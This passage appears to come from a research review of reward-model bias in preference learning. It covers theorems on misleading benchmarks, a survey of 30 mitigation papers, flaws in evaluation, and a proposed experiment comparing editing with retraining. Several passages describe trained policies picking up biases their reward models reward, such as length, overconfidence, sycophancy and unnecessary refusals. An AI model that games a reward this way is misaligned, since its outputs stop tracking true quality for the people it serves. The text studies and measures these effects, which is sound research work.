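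Neither theorem establishes how often benchmarks mislead in practice. The first proves that four awkward starting policies exist, and ordinary policies might be similar enough for benchmark gains to be a useful guide. Some evidence suggests we shouldn't assume this. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite a RewardBench 2 finding that a high score can fail to carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. In the experiments of Shinoda and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter INF scored 96.6 percent on RewardBench and the 2-billion-parameter GRM scored 89.0 percent, but Gemma policies trained on their labels had almost the same length-controlled win rate (59.0 and 58.8 percent).

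The second theorem also has limits. It uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones. It requires a measurement of true quality on the trained policy's own text, which developers lack when they resort to a reward model. It covers only the listed features, so it can certify at most that optimization didn't shift to any of them, and it would have missed an unlisted habit like "galactic".

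### A survey of 30 mitigation papers

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to certify that it had removed a bias without shifting optimization to another.

| Evidence about the policy | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but without tracking a stated list of other biases | 12 |
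| No measurement of the change in quality | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row, Huang and colleagues' length calibration and Fein and colleagues' length edit, showed the decline only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. The length edit improved four of the five reward models. Three of the survey's authors also co-wrote the length edit paper, so they were at least willing to criticize their own work.

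The most notable omission was confidence. None of the 30 works measured it in the trained policies' responses, even though a length penalty can make a policy overconfident.

Although none of these works certified success, some may have succeeded. The survey applies a standard that was not available when they were written, and a developer might reasonably accept a small change in another habit if quality improves. The 12 works in the second row are decent evidence of better policies if their measures of quality are sound. This condition matters because a judge that gives confident answers higher scores would count a shift toward confidence as an improvement.

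Among the internal edits, BiasReducer comes closest to meeting the standard. The main gap is that Liu and colleagues didn't report the judge's marks for unsupported confidence.

### Weak points in individual evaluations

A limit on average accuracy loss, such as the 5 points that Fein and colleagues allowed or the 2 points in BiasReducer, can't rule out a reversed preference. The calibrated FsfairX lost only 0.05 points of average accuracy on RM-Bench because gains on Hard pairs almost canceled the losses on Easy ones.

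Shinoda and colleagues tuned CIRM on 500 RewardBench examples, trying 100 of 16,807 possible combinations of neuron counts, then tested it on the rest of RewardBench. Keeping the test examples separate prevents a combination that happened to suit the 500 tuning examples from directly inflating the result. But both sets come from the same sources, so an edit that exploited a peculiarity of RewardBench would still score well.

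Training data can overlap substantially with benchmarks. Before building BiasReducer's edits, Liu and colleagues removed 13 percent of their 77,004 preference pairs because they shared a prompt or 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. Some of these matches may be harmless common phrases, but researchers who skip this step could mistake memorization for better judgment. The risk is greater for retraining, since a network with billions of adjustable weights can memorize far more than an edit along a few directions.

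Synthetic contrast pairs, made by having a model rewrite a response, isolate one attribute, but only in the form that model gives it. Sun and colleagues inspected 50 of their 500 Markdown pairs and found no change in meaning, but with a sample of that size, up to about 6 percent of the pairs could still be faulty.

Natural responses avoid the quirks of a rewriter, but selecting pairs by the outcome of a vote creates another problem. In Arena-StyleConflict, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the shorter response won. Suppose the longer response is better in 70 percent of pairs before this selection, and people vote correctly 75 percent of the time. The shorter response then wins deservedly in 22.5 percent of all pairs and by mistake in 17.5 percent, so about 44 percent of the benchmark's labels are wrong. A perfect reward model would score about 56 percent, while one that always picked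 the shorter response would score 100 percent. The true error rates are unknown, but a higher score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a better reward model.

A language-model judge that shares the reward model's bias can misjudge the effect of an edit. Suppose an edit lowers a policy's true quality by 0.3 points and raises its confidence by 0.5 units. A judge that adds one point per unit of confidence would report an improvement of 0.2 points. Telling the judge to ignore confidence may help, but it may not comply. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward that the policy optimized.

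Human judges can also disagree. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental health responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, so averaging more ratings would not have revealed a single correct answer.

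### Which problems also affect data-side studies

The first theorem also applies to retrained reward models. Lamparth and colleagues prove it for edits and expect, without proving, that it extends to changes in the data used for DPO. But it extends immediately to retraining an ordinary reward model, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the second reward came from an edit or retraining.

Data-side studies also depend on language-model judges. RRM, Crome, and Kim and colleagues all used them to evaluate policies. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judgments, but only to test reward models. Kim and colleagues also reported accuracy on human comparisons in which the shorter answer won. This test selects pairs by their outcome, as Arena-StyleConflict does.

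Synthetic contrast pairs are a bigger problem for retraining than for editing. If one language model writes both the training pairs and the test pairs, a retrained reward model can raise its score by learning that model's phrasing. A one-direction edit can also pick up some of this phrasing, but less of it. Editing studies have more trouble with choices made after seeing the test data, such as how strong to make HARVE's edits and which edits to use in BiasReducer. An engineer could give a retrained model the same advantage, for example by using unlabeled test responses to decide which biases to write into the training pairs.

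### A fair test of editing against retraining

A fair test would start from a reward model with a known bias, such as RM-Mistral, and compare five versions of it:

- the original
- an internal edit
- the original network with only its reward head refitted
- a version fine-tuned on pairs that target the bias
- a version fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary pairs

The last version separates the effect of targeting from that of extra training, as in the RewardExplainer experiments.

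Apart from the ordinary-data control, every correction would use the same 2,000 labeled pairs, including the same rewrites, plus 500 pairs for tuning. Each method would get 20 tuning trials. None of this data could overlap with the tests. The experimenters would report computing time separately, since equalizing it would hide a practical difference between the methods.

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are suitable starting policies because they come from different families and have already worked with RM-Mistral. Four GRPO runs for each combination of reward and policy would make 40 runs, which is a lot, but the models are small, and Lamparth and colleagues already ran 12 for their length penalty experiment. The accuracy of their most heavily penalized policies varied so much between runs that fewer than four per combination would be risky.

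The experimenters would save each policy at regular intervals and compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, for example at 2, 5 and 10.

Before training, they would choose several biases to track, including at least length, formatting, stated confidence, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy. The sycophancy test would cover helpful agreement as well as caving. To look for habits missing from the list, they could rank words and phrases by how much their frequency rises during training. This ranking takes a few lines of code and would have put "galactic" near the top.

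TriviaQA and GSM8K would measure accuracy without a judge, and asking the policy for a probability with each TriviaQA answer would show whether its confidence still tracks correctness. Scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how well the policy writes essays or gives advice, so people would also compare a few hundred open-ended responses without knowing which reward was used to train the policy that wrote each one.

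The experimenters would make every choice about the corrections, such as edit strength and fine-tuning settings, using only the first starting policy. They would then train the second policy with the same five reward models. If editing beats retraining for one policy and loses for the other, the better method depends on the policy, and a score on a fixed test set could not have shown which to use.
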